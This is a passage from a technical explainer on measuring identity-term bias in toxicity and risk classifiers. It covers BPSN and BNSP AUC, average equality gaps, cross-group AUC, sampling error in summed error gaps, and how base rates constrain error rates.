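| Term | BPSN AUC, @1 | BPSN AUC, @6 | Non-toxic AEG, @1 | Non-toxic AEG, @6 |
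|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The initial version scored a harmless sentence with "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. The later version ordered 91% of such pairs correctly. Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all 20 terms in both versions, so even the initial version could tell toxic from harmless sentences about the same group.

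The mitigation looks much less effective when measured by the AEGs. For "gay", the gap on harmless sentences fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. This means that a harmless sentence with the word outscored 98% of harmless sentences without it before the mitigation, and 97% afterwards. The gap grew for "bisexual", "queer" and "black". Over the 20 terms, the average size of the gap fell only from about 0.24 to 0.22.

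Both results can be true because AEG measures how often one score exceeds another, not by how much. If other harmless sentences score below 0.10 and those with "gay" drop from 0.80 to 0.30, the AEG stays at 0.50, but far fewer of the sentences with "gay" outscore toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues conclude that the later model still scores these sentences too high, though by less. The BPSN values matter more for a site that only needs to separate toxic from harmless comments. The AEGs would matter more for a site that sorts comments by score, because harmless comments about gay people would still come after nearly all other harmless comments.

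Toxic sentences about straight people had the opposite problem and tended to score too low. In the initial version, "straight" had a BNSP AUC of 0.94, the lowest of the 20, and a toxic AEG of −0.18. In the later version, its BNSP AUC rose to 0.98, but its toxic AEG fell further, to −0.21.

### High AUCs with unequal error rates

Even perfect AUCs do not ensure equal error rates at the threshold a site uses. Consider these invented scores:

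| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Group | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.87, 0.92, 0.97 |

Every toxic text outscores every harmless one, so subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC are all 1. A site with a threshold of 0.75 makes no errors, but one with a threshold of 0.50 flags all of the group's harmless texts and none of the background's. Perfect AUCs guarantee that a good common threshold exists, but the site still has to find it. An evaluator could see this risk here from the non-toxic AEG, which is 0.50.

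A model's BPSN AUC can improve while its error gap at a fixed threshold gets worse. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues released, and a second version that gave extra weight to comments from rare combinations of group and label. The error gap in the table is the group's error rate minus the background's at a threshold of 0.5, counting false positives and false negatives together.

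| Comments mentioning | BPSN AUC, standard | BPSN AUC, reweighted | Error gap, standard | Error gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.167 | 0.228 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.165 | 0.126 |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| Women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.036 | 0.041 |

Reweighting raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups in the study, but the error gap widened for four of the seven groups with a published error gap. Some of these changes are small. The test set has only 276 comments about white people, so an increase of 0.018 amounts to about five comments.

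The score distributions explain how the two measures can diverge. Among harmless comments about white people, the average score fell from 0.214 to 0.129, which helped BPSN AUC. But the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, or from one comment to about 19. A site that automatically deletes comments above 0.9 would remove more harmless ones than before. In BPSN AUC, a harmless comment that barely outscores a toxic one counts the same as one that scores 0.99.

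Some of the improvement in BPSN AUC also came with a drop in BNSP AUC, which fell from 0.948 to 0.830 for comments about white people. When a classifier gives a group's texts lower scores, fewer of the group's harmless texts rank above toxic background texts, which raises BPSN AUC. But more of the group's toxic texts rank below harmless background texts, which lowers BNSP AUC and doesn't show up in BPSN AUC.

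AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also doesn't measure calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 85% of texts with a score of 0.85 are toxic. Surana found that the average distance between scores and actual toxicity rates was 0.077 larger for comments about white people than for the background. With reweighting, the difference grew to 0.232.

#### Equal AUCs for two groups

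Requiring two groups to have the same AUC doesn't solve the threshold problem either. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives an example in which a bank lends to applicants whose scores exceed a threshold. Bad borrowers have the same score distribution in both groups. Good borrowers in one group mostly score close to 1, with a few low scores, while those in the other are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. The two groups have equal BNSP AUCs, so good borrowers from both groups are equally likely to outscore a bad borrower.

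At a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of the good borrowers in the first group and 60% in the second. The rates are equal only at 0.72, where both are 20%. But at that threshold about a quarter of bad borrowers get loans, which the bank may not be able to afford. Two curves that enclose equal areas must cross somewhere, but the areas don't determine where.

Vogel and colleagues instead train the model to match the groups' score distributions at chosen points, such as the high scores where a bank would set its threshold. They tried both approaches on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States. Equalizing BPSN AUC for African-American and other defendants worked for the curves as a whole, but African-American non-reoffenders still had slightly more errors in the top quarter of scores, where a court might well set its threshold. Matching the distributions at an eighth and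 a quarter removed most of that difference, with little loss of overall AUC.

The simpler option for an evaluator who already knows the threshold is to report each group's FPR and FNR at that threshold, alongside the AUCs. The AUCs are more useful when many sites will run a model at different thresholds, as with Perspective.

### What a zero average equality gap guarantees

If a group and the background have equal error rates at every threshold, both AEGs are zero. But a zero AEG guarantees equal error rates only at some threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Borkan and colleagues prove this for FNRs and the toxic AEG, and the same argument applies to FPRs and the non-toxic AEG. If the average difference is zero, the differences are either zero at every threshold or positive at some and negative at others. In the second case, assuming that scores vary continuously, the difference must be zero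 at some threshold in between.

The paper also remarks that an AEG of zero means the two distributions have identical means. This is true of some symmetrical distributions but false in general, as four harmless texts from each set can show:

| | Scores | Mean | FPR at 0.30 | FPR at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.24, 0.28, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.30 | 50% | 0% |
| Group | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

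The group's two low scores are below every background score, and its two high scores are above every one. The background score is therefore higher in 8 of 16 pairs, and the AEG is zero. But the means differ by 0.20, and at a threshold of 0.50 the classifier flags half of the group's harmless texts and none of the background's. Apart from thresholds that flag everything or nothing, the two flag rates are equal only at thresholds between 0.28 and 0.32, where the classifier flags half of all harmless texts.

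Equal means don't imply an AEG of zero either. If three background texts score 0.10 and one scores 0.90, their mean is 0.30. If every group text scores 0.30, the means match, but the background text scores higher in only a quarter of the pairs, so the AEG is 0.25. An AEG of zero means only that neither set tends to outscore the other.

### Combining the metrics into one score

Five metrics for each of 50 identity terms come to 250 numbers. That is useful for diagnosis but doesn't settle which of two models is better. Jigsaw needed a single score for a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle in 2019, which attracted more than 3,000 teams according to Jigsaw's slides. Its formula used the three bias AUCs and the ordinary AUC on all comments, and left out the AEGs:

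Score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(subgroup AUC) + 0.25 × M(BPSN AUC) + 0.25 × M(BNSP AUC)

M combines the values of one metric across the N groups, of which there were nine in the competition:

M(m) = ((1/N) Σₛ mₛᵖ)^(1/p), with p = −5,

where mₛ is the metric's value for group s. With p = 1 this would be the ordinary average, and as p becomes more negative it approaches the lowest value. At −5 it gives extra weight to the worst-served groups without ignoring the others.

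Suppose eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.60. The ordinary average is 0.91, but M is 0.83. Raising the worst group to 0.70 increases M by 0.06, while raising one of the other groups from 0.95 to 1 increases it by only 0.002. A team therefore had a strong reason to work on the worst group.

The formula still involves choices that the data can't justify. It gives M(BNSP AUC) and M(BPSN AUC) equal weight, although a site may care more about one kind of error. The three bias terms also cover only nine groups: men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people and people with mental illness. A classifier could therefore treat transgender people badly without affecting any of these terms. A high score is also compatible with very unequal error rates. The invented classifier with perfect AUCs would score 1, even though at a threshold of 0.50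 it flags every harmless text about the group.

Researchers still use the power mean. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), a study of explainable hate speech detection, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), on compressed language models, both compute it separately for subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* adopts the three values from earlier work on the same dataset. Computing them separately keeps false positives distinct from false negatives, but does not show which group is affected.

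Small changes in the code can alter what the score measures. The grading code in mlebench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses the same weights and the same p. But it first converts every submitted score to 0 or 1, with a cut-off of 0.5. An AUC on such scores is simply 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so

BPSN AUC = 1 − (group FPR + background FNR)/2.

In the first worked example, the group's FPR at 0.5 is 50% and the background's FNR is 25%, so BPSN AUC would be 0.625 instead of 0.75. The metric now depends on a threshold, and halving all of a classifier's scores could turn an excellent result into one no better than chance. AUCs from this code are not comparable with AUCs computed from the original scores.

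### Within-group and cross-group AUC in other fields

The dispute over which AUC to compare also arises outside content moderation. COMPAS, the source of the reoffending dataset, is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk. The journalism organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its maker replied in part that the tool's AUC was about the same within each group. Kallus and Zhou, in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, argue that this comparison cannot settle the matter, and propose the cross-group AUC, or xAUC:

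xAUC(a, b) = Pr(a positive from group a outscores a negative from group b)

One model trained on the COMPAS data treated not reoffending as the positive outcome. Its within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which suggests a slight advantage for Black defendants. But a Black non-reoffender outscored a white reoffender only 60.4% of the time, while a white non-reoffender outscored a Black reoffender 81.3% of the time. The standard errors were about 0.02, so the 0.21 gap between these rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

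With only two groups, each is the other's background, so the two xAUCs are the same as the BNSP and BPSN AUCs. Their difference measures a score shift in a single number. For "gay" on the templated sentences, BNSP AUC minus BPSN AUC was 0.43 in Perspective's initial version and 0.16 in the later one.

Kallus and Zhou also point out that an average can hide extreme cases. In the COMPAS data, 15 white reoffenders ranked above nearly all Black non-reoffenders. They suggest plotting the result for each individual. In comment moderation, this would mean finding, for each harmless comment about a group, the share of toxic background comments that outscore it. They are cautious about treating any xAUC gap as unfair, because drawing people at random from each combination of group and outcome makes the moral assumption that these combinations have equal standing, whatever their shares of the population.

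Cross-group comparisons also depend on labels meaning the same thing for every group. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) generalizes xAUC to a table with an entry for every ordered pair of groups. It reports that labels are sometimes less consistent across groups than within them, for example when sports experts rate sports videos and cooking experts rate cooking videos. Toxicity labels could have the same problem if raters are quicker to call a comment toxic when it mentions one group than when it mentions another. BPSN AUC would then change with the raters' standards even if the classifier's scores did not.

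Recent papers differ in which kind of AUC they use. *FairPOT* (2025), a method for adjusting risk scores, measures unfairness by the xAUC difference. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) considers both within-group and cross-group AUCs, and warns against raising the lowest of them without maintaining the overall AUC. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, compares only within-group AUCs. These don't detect a uniform shift in one group's scores, but *KAISEN* also checks error rates and calibration.

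Per-group AUCs also need careful interpretation when the classifier is a language model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models as hate speech detectors and found that average AUC was highest for texts targeting LGBTQ+ people (0.69) and lowest for texts targeting women (0.57). One small model had an AUC of 0.48 for texts targeting Black people, no better than chance. The low values show that the models struggle to separate hateful from harmless texts about these groups. The higher within-group AUC for LGBTQ+ people doesn't rule out excessive false positives.

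AUC, like FPR and FNR, does not show how often a flag is correct, because that also depends on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a critique of tools that predict violence, estimates that with an AUC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" flags are right at a base rate of 50%, but only about 10% at a base rate of 3%. Two groups with the same AUC can therefore differ greatly in the share of their flags that are wrong if their base rates differ.

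## Sampling error in summed gaps

Every error rate in a bias evaluation is an estimate from a limited number of texts. Even if a classifier's true false-positive rate is the same for every identity term, chance will put some measured rates above the average and others below it. Because FPED adds the absolute values of these deviations, they all increase the total rather than cancelling as they would in a signed sum.

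On a templated test set, sampling error comes from the choice of sentences. A deterministic classifier has an exact error rate on the sentences the evaluator wrote, but those sentences represent a larger set that the evaluator could have written. The "true" rate is the rate over that larger set.

### The upward bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower's *De-biasing "bias" measurement* proves that the mean absolute deviation is too high on average. Write Yₜ for a group's measured rate, μₜ for its true rate, and Ȳ and μ̄ for the averages over T groups. The absolute value is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality its expected value is at least the absolute value of the expectation:

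E[(1/T) Σₜ |Yₜ − Ȳ|] ≥ (1/T) Σₜ |E[Yₜ − Ȳ]| = (1/T) Σₜ |μₜ − μ̄|.

When terms are equally frequent, FPED is T times the mean absolute deviation, so the expected FPED is also at least as large as the true FPED. It is strictly larger if at least one term's measured gap could be either positive or negative by chance.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate when there are no real gaps. Suppose that every term has n harmless sentences and a true FPR of p, and that errors are independent. Each measured gap then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)(1 − 1/T)/n). The average absolute value of a normally distributed gap is about 0.80 standard deviations, so

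E[FPED] ≈ 0.80 × T × √(p(1 − p)(1 − 1/T)/n).

| Terms | Harmless sentences per term | True FPR of every term | Expected FPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 757 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3,785 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 288 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In the first row, about 95% of tests would give an FPED between 0.34 and 0.52, although the classifier treats all terms alike. The third row has the same total number of sentences as the first, but they are divided among only ten terms, so there are fewer gaps to add up and each rate is more precise.

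Sampling error matters little for a classifier as biased as Dixon and colleagues' baseline, whose FPED was probably about 7.4 per model. It matters more after a successful mitigation, because chance inflates small gaps much more than large ones. In the setting of the first row, a true gap of 0.02 would measure 0.0203 on average, but one of 0.005 would measure 0.0095. Zhang and colleagues' reweighted model had an FPED of 0.085 at an overall FPR of 0.001. If errors were independent and there were no real gaps, chance alone would produce an FPED of about 0.05 at that FPR.

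#### More groups with the same data

Lum and colleagues tested six summaries of group disparity by simulation, including the mean absolute deviation, the variance and the highest rate minus the lowest. They divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, with true rates evenly spaced up to 0.9, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An evaluator who compared the disparity across 15 age groups with the disparity across 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model was less fair across languages even if the true disparities were the same. This pattern depends on the groups being equal in size, since a few groups of very different sizes can produce more error than many groups of equal size.

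Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made a related mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench* and then worked out its size. They asked language models to assess job applicants, borrowers and patients whose profiles were identical except for the name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. They compared the range of the six scores with the difference between two runs on the same input. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the excess came from comparing six numbers with two.

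### Sentences from the same template

The formula for the expected FPED assumes independent errors, but templated test sets put every term into the same sentences. If a sentence is hard to classify, the classifier may wrongly flag it with many of the terms. Errors shared by every term raise all the FPRs equally, so the gaps don't change. If the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes for every term, FPED is zero, however few sentences the test set has.

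To compare two terms, an evaluator therefore needs to count the sentences on which the decisions differ. Let b be the number of sentences the classifier flags only with the first term, and c the number it flags only with the second. The difference in FPR is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n when b and c are similar. With 757 sentences and an FPR of 0.10 for both terms, independent errors would make the decisions differ on about 136 sentences, which gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If they differ on only 15 sentences, the standard error is 0.5 points. If every pair of the 50 terms overlapped that much, the expected FPED without real gaps would be about 0.14 instead of 0.43.

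However, the shared sentences also resemble one another. In the later, five-template version of Dixon and colleagues' set, the name template supplies 720 of each term's 757 harmless sentences. A classifier that flags "Sam is a great gay" will probably flag it with another name too. The 720 sentences give a precise error rate for that one wording but almost no information about other wordings.

When Seshadri and colleagues reworded this template, FPED had a standard deviation of 1.98 across the rewordings. If the 720 sentences per term were independent, sampling error would give FPED a standard deviation of at most about 0.13. An interval that assumes this independence would therefore be far too narrow for a claim about other wordings.

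A statistical test has the same limitation if it treats the wording as fixed. The same researchers used paired t-tests to check whether a sentiment model scored sentences about men and women differently. They ran a separate test for each of seven templates and 40 rewordings. For 13 of the rewordings, the result differed from the original template's. Nine significant differences disappeared, three new ones appeared, and one changed direction.

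### Resampling and testing by template

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. If the claim is about wording in general, the evaluator should draw whole templates, each with its sentences for every term and name. This preserves the pairing between terms and the similarity between sentences from the same template. With five templates, the interval will be unreliable because five wordings are too few to show how much wording varies.

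Wang and Song had 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, each with a version for all seven groups. They drew 2,000 samples of templates and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling also lets an evaluator test a change between two versions of a classifier, by recalculating both on the same templates each time. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to the prompt, DeepSeek Flash's excess miss rate for women fell from 4.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −4.1 to 0.5 points, so the drop could have been due to chance. Hy4 Preview's excess for immigrants rose by 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.1, which is much stronger evidence of a change.

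False-positive gaps were less certain because there were fewer harmless templates. GLM-5.3-Flash had an excess false-positive rate of 3.6 points for Black people, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The study calculated 28 such intervals, one for each combination of model and group. Even with no real gaps, one or two of the 28 would be expected to exclude zero, so this interval is weak evidence of a real gap.

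#### A permutation test

A bootstrap interval for FPED is a poor way to check whether all terms have equal error rates, because FPED cannot be negative and will nearly always be above zero. Morla and colleagues describe a test that avoids this problem. If the name on a profile makes no difference, the six scores for that profile could equally well have come in any order. They shuffle the group labels within each set of matched profiles, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. With B shuffles, the p-value is

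p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

The test shuffles labels only within each profile, which preserves the pairing, and it does not assume a normal distribution. To apply it to FPED, an evaluator would shuffle the terms within each template, keeping each term's sentences from that template together. The average FPED across shuffles shows how large a value to expect by chance.

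A permutation test needs a statistic that can change when the labels are shuffled. Morla and colleagues could not use the average range of scores within a set, because shuffling the labels leaves every set's range the same and the p-value would always be 1. They used the range of the group averages instead. FPED has a similar problem if one template supplies 95% of the sentences. Shuffling the terms within that template mostly reorders the same error rates, so FPED barely changes. Giving every template equal weight avoids this.

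The size of the gaps and their consistency can support different conclusions. In four of Morla and colleagues' hiring tests, the permutation test found a small but consistent difference, with white men's names scoring lowest, although the range within each set was not clearly larger than expected by chance. In two other tests, the ranges were larger than expected by chance, but no group scored consistently higher or lower.

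### Correcting the variance

The upward bias of FPED has no simple correction, because it depends on how large the true gaps are. The variance of the groups' rates does have one. If σₜ² is the sampling variance of group t's measured rate, then E[Yₜ²] = μₜ² + σₜ². If the groups' errors are independent, the average has E[Ȳ²] = μ̄² + (1/T²) Σₜ σₜ². Therefore

E[Σₜ (Yₜ − Ȳ)²] = E[Σₜ Yₜ² − TȲ²] = Σₜ (μₜ − μ̄)² + ((T − 1)/T) Σₜ σₜ².

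Dividing by T − 1 gives

E[measured variance] = true variance + (1/T) Σₜ σₜ².

The measured variance is too high by the average sampling variance. An evaluator can estimate this excess by averaging Yₜ(1 − Yₜ)/nₜ over the terms, then subtract it. Suppose 50 terms with 757 harmless sentences each have an average FPR of about 0.10 and a measured variance of 0.00020 (a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points). Subtracting the average sampling variance of about 0.00012 leaves 0.00008 (a standard deviation of 0.9 points). If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues replace it with zero. They credit the formula to William Cochran, who published it in 1954.

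The estimate of the sampling variance is unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier flags none of a group's five harmless comments, the estimate Yₜ(1 − Yₜ)/nₜ is zero, as if the group's FPR were known exactly.

The correction also assumes that different groups have different texts. On a templated set, shared errors don't add to the variance between terms, so subtracting the full σₜ² would remove too much and could hide a real disparity. If the errors for any two terms have a correlation of ρ, the amount to subtract is (1 − ρ)σₜ².

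#### The second correction

The corrected variance is a single number, and an evaluator also needs to know how uncertain it is. Bootstrapping it introduces a further error. The measured rates already contain sampling noise, and drawing new samples from the same data adds a second round of it. With n texts in a group and a true rate of μ, a bootstrapped rate Y* has a variance of

Var(Y*) = E[Var(Y* | Y)] + Var(E[Y* | Y]) = 2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n².

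This is almost twice the original sampling variance, so one correction removes only about half the noise. Lum and colleagues' double-corrected estimator subtracts the whole amount from each bootstrapped variance, using Y* in place of μ.

They tested the resulting 95% intervals on 100 simulated groups with about 5,000 people in total. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true rates were either all 0.8 or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often the interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

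| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups have the same true rate, the true variance between them is zero, but the ordinary interval never includes zero because every bootstrap sample has some variation between groups. With 50 people per group and a rate of 0.8, correcting once still leaves a spurious variance of about 0.003, equivalent to a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points. An evaluator using either interval would have found a nonexistent disparity in every one of these simulations.

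#### The Adult income data

Lum and colleagues also applied the method to the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and tested it on 30% of the records. White people made up 86% of the test set, while American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9%. The oldest of the eight age groups accounted for 0.1%, or about 15 people.

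For both race and age, the ordinary intervals for the variance in the true-positive rate (1 minus the false-negative rate) excluded zero, but the double-corrected intervals included it. An evaluator relying on the ordinary intervals would have reported a clear disparity that the data do not establish. But the corrected result doesn't show that the model is fair, because some groups are so small that a large disparity could easily go undetected.

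### Estimates for small groups

Leaving out small groups is a simple response to noisy rates, but it can change a study's conclusions. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a mitigation method on 14 model-dataset combinations with large disparities, and it reduced the disparity in nine. Each of the other five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the method on separate data. But a minimum size removes some groups from the evaluation. Lum and colleagues object that this could further marginalize people who are already marginalized.

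Another approach keeps every group and pulls its measured rate towards the others. In its simplest form, the estimate is

w × (group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = τ²/(τ² + σₜ²),

where τ² is the variance of the true rates. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.10, a group with 20 harmless texts gets a weight of about 0.36 on its own rate, and one with 500 gets about 0.93. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, extend this to overlapping attributes, so that the estimate for women over 64 can draw on data about other women and other people over 64. Their method can also use summary results from other organizations that have tested the same model. With that additional data, it was the only method they tested that consistently did better than both the separate group rates and a single overall rate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating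 model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) addresses the same problem with a regression model. In its diabetes example, almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people.

*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) adds imaginary texts to a small group, with the same mix of correct and incorrect decisions as the background. Suppose a classifier flags 8 of a group's 20 harmless texts, an FPR of 40%. In the background, half of the texts are harmless and the classifier flags 10% of those. Adding 20 imaginary texts therefore adds ten harmless ones, one of them flagged, and the group's FPR falls to 9/30, or 30%. In tests on two datasets, this method brought the rates measured on small samples closer, on average, to the rate for the whole group.

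But these methods shrink the differences that a bias evaluation is meant to measure. In the example, the gap from the background falls from 30 to 20 percentage points, even if 40% is the group's true rate. The adjusted rates also vary less than the true ones. With the ideal weight w and groups of equal size, their variance is w times the true variance, so an FPED calculated from them would tend to be too low. The adjusted rates are better for estimating one group's error rate than for adding up gaps. Briscoe and colleagues also propose a test that leaves the group's rate unadjusted and calculates how unusual it would be if the group had the background's true rate.

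### Variation between training runs

None of these methods account for randomness in training. Developers usually set some of a network's initial weights at random and train it on examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and two runs that differ only in the seed can have similar accuracy but different error gaps.

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, measured this for toxicity classifiers. They compared texts that mention a topic such as religion with texts that don't, and took the larger of the differences in FPR and true-positive rate. On HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, one large model had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 to 0.80 with every seed, while its gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. On the much larger set of comments from the Kaggle competition, gaps varied by up to 0.05. A developer who trained the HateXplain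 model only once could have reported a modest gap or a severe one, with almost the same balanced accuracy.

More test data does not reduce the variation between seeds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate, the results spanned 4.68 percentage points, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. In a separate test on accents, they increased the number of test recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. The bootstrap interval for the gap became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. Training on about twice as much data, from more varied recordings, did reduce the seed's influence on most measures.

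Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and they calculate how large a difference between two models must be to exceed the variation between seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, two single runs must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. With R runs of each version, the threshold for the difference between their averages falls to 2.77σ/√R. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, a developer needs about 15.7σ²/d² runs of each version. If FPED has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, detecting a difference of 1 takes four runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 0.5 takes 16. These numbers are a rough guide, because an estimate of σ from only a few runs is imprecise.

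Dixon and colleagues ran each version ten times, so their drop in FPED of about 2.1 per model would exceed the threshold unless the standard deviation between runs was above 2.4, a third of the baseline's FPED. Other mitigation results are less certain. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes 25 versions of the language model BERT, trained identically except for the random seed. Fairness varied so much between them that the researchers questioned the value of common mitigation methods.

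Averaging each term's FPR over the runs before calculating FPED can hide bias in the individual models. If a classifier over-flags "gay" in one run, "Muslim" in the next and a different term in each later run, the gaps largely cancel in the averages. Calculating FPED for each run and then averaging the results avoids this. That average describes the training method, but a site's users are affected by the error rates of the particular model the site uses.

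## Error gaps when groups appear in different kinds of text

Templated test sets put every group in the same sentences, whereas real comments mention Christians, Muslims and gay people in different discussions, some of which contain more abuse than others. A gap in error rates between two groups may therefore come from the identity terms, the rest of the text, or the raters who labelled it.

### Real comments labelled by people

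Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million forum comments, and several raters judged how toxic each one was. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races or ethnicities, and disabilities the comment referred to, choosing from a list. These identity labels cover wording that a list of identity terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage".

Overall, 8% of comments are toxic, compared with 15.0% of those about men, 22.8% of those about heterosexual people, and 28.4% of those about gay people. Heterosexual people are rarely the ones attacked, so their high figure suggests that the topic of a comment matters as well as its target.

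The comments with identity labels are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used a model to find some that were likely to mention a group. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, counted 405,130 labelled comments. By their figures, 14.9% of those that mention any identity are toxic, compared with 6.8% of those that mention none. The background base rate is therefore 8%, 6.8% or something in between, depending on which comments an evaluator includes.

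Borkan and colleagues ran Perspective's initial and later models on these comments and found more bias than on the templated sentences. The AUCs were lower and varied more between groups. The groups that fared worst were largely the same as on the templates. Scores were most inflated for comments about gay, Black and Jewish people, and least inflated for comments about men, Christians and Asian people. The models also had more trouble telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group, which had been almost trivial with the simple templated sentences.

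The mitigation helped mainly with short comments (under 100 characters). In the initial model, the scores of toxic and harmless short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely. The later model scored the harmless ones lower. Scores for short comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless training text for those groups. Little changed across comments of all lengths. The mitigation may not have generalized to longer comments, which also had less bias to remove. Testing only on short templated sentences would have overstated the benefit for a site with long comments.

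### Base rates and precision

A larger gap on real comments doesn't prove that identity terms have a larger effect there. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities constrain one another: the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate, the base rate p, and precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are truly toxic. In any set of texts,

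FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take N texts, of which a fraction p are toxic. The classifier flags pN(1 − FNR) toxic texts. For each of these, it also flags (1 − precision)/precision harmless texts. Dividing the number of flagged harmless texts by the total number of harmless texts, (1 − p)N, gives the FPR.

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 both on all the forum comments and on those about gay people:

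| Per 1,000 comments | All comments | Comments about gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 284 |
| Toxic and flagged | 56 | 199 |
| Harmless | 920 | 716 |
| Harmless but flagged | 24 | 85 |
| **FPR** | **2.6%** | **11.9%** |

The classifier has the same precision and FNR in both columns, yet its FPR is 4.6 times as high for comments about gay people. When two groups have equal precision and equal FNRs, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their odds of abuse, p/(1 − p).

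Reichert and colleagues trained several toxicity classifiers on the forum comments and found false positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mention an identity, which they took as evidence of bias. But with equal precision and equal false negative rates, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a ratio of 2.4, so a gap of this size could arise even if flags were equally reliable for both kinds of comment.

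Chouldechova's example was the risk tool COMPAS. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and a "high-risk" score was about equally reliable for both groups. With equal FNRs, the FPR would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their FNR was actually lower, which raised their FPR to almost twice that of white defendants.

#### What the identity rules out

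If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier that catches any toxic texts and has equal FPRs and equal FNRs must have unequal precision. If the classifier in the table also had an FPR of 2.6% and an FNR of 30% for comments about gay people, its precision on them would be 91%, compared with 70% overall. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a perfect classifier would have all three equal.

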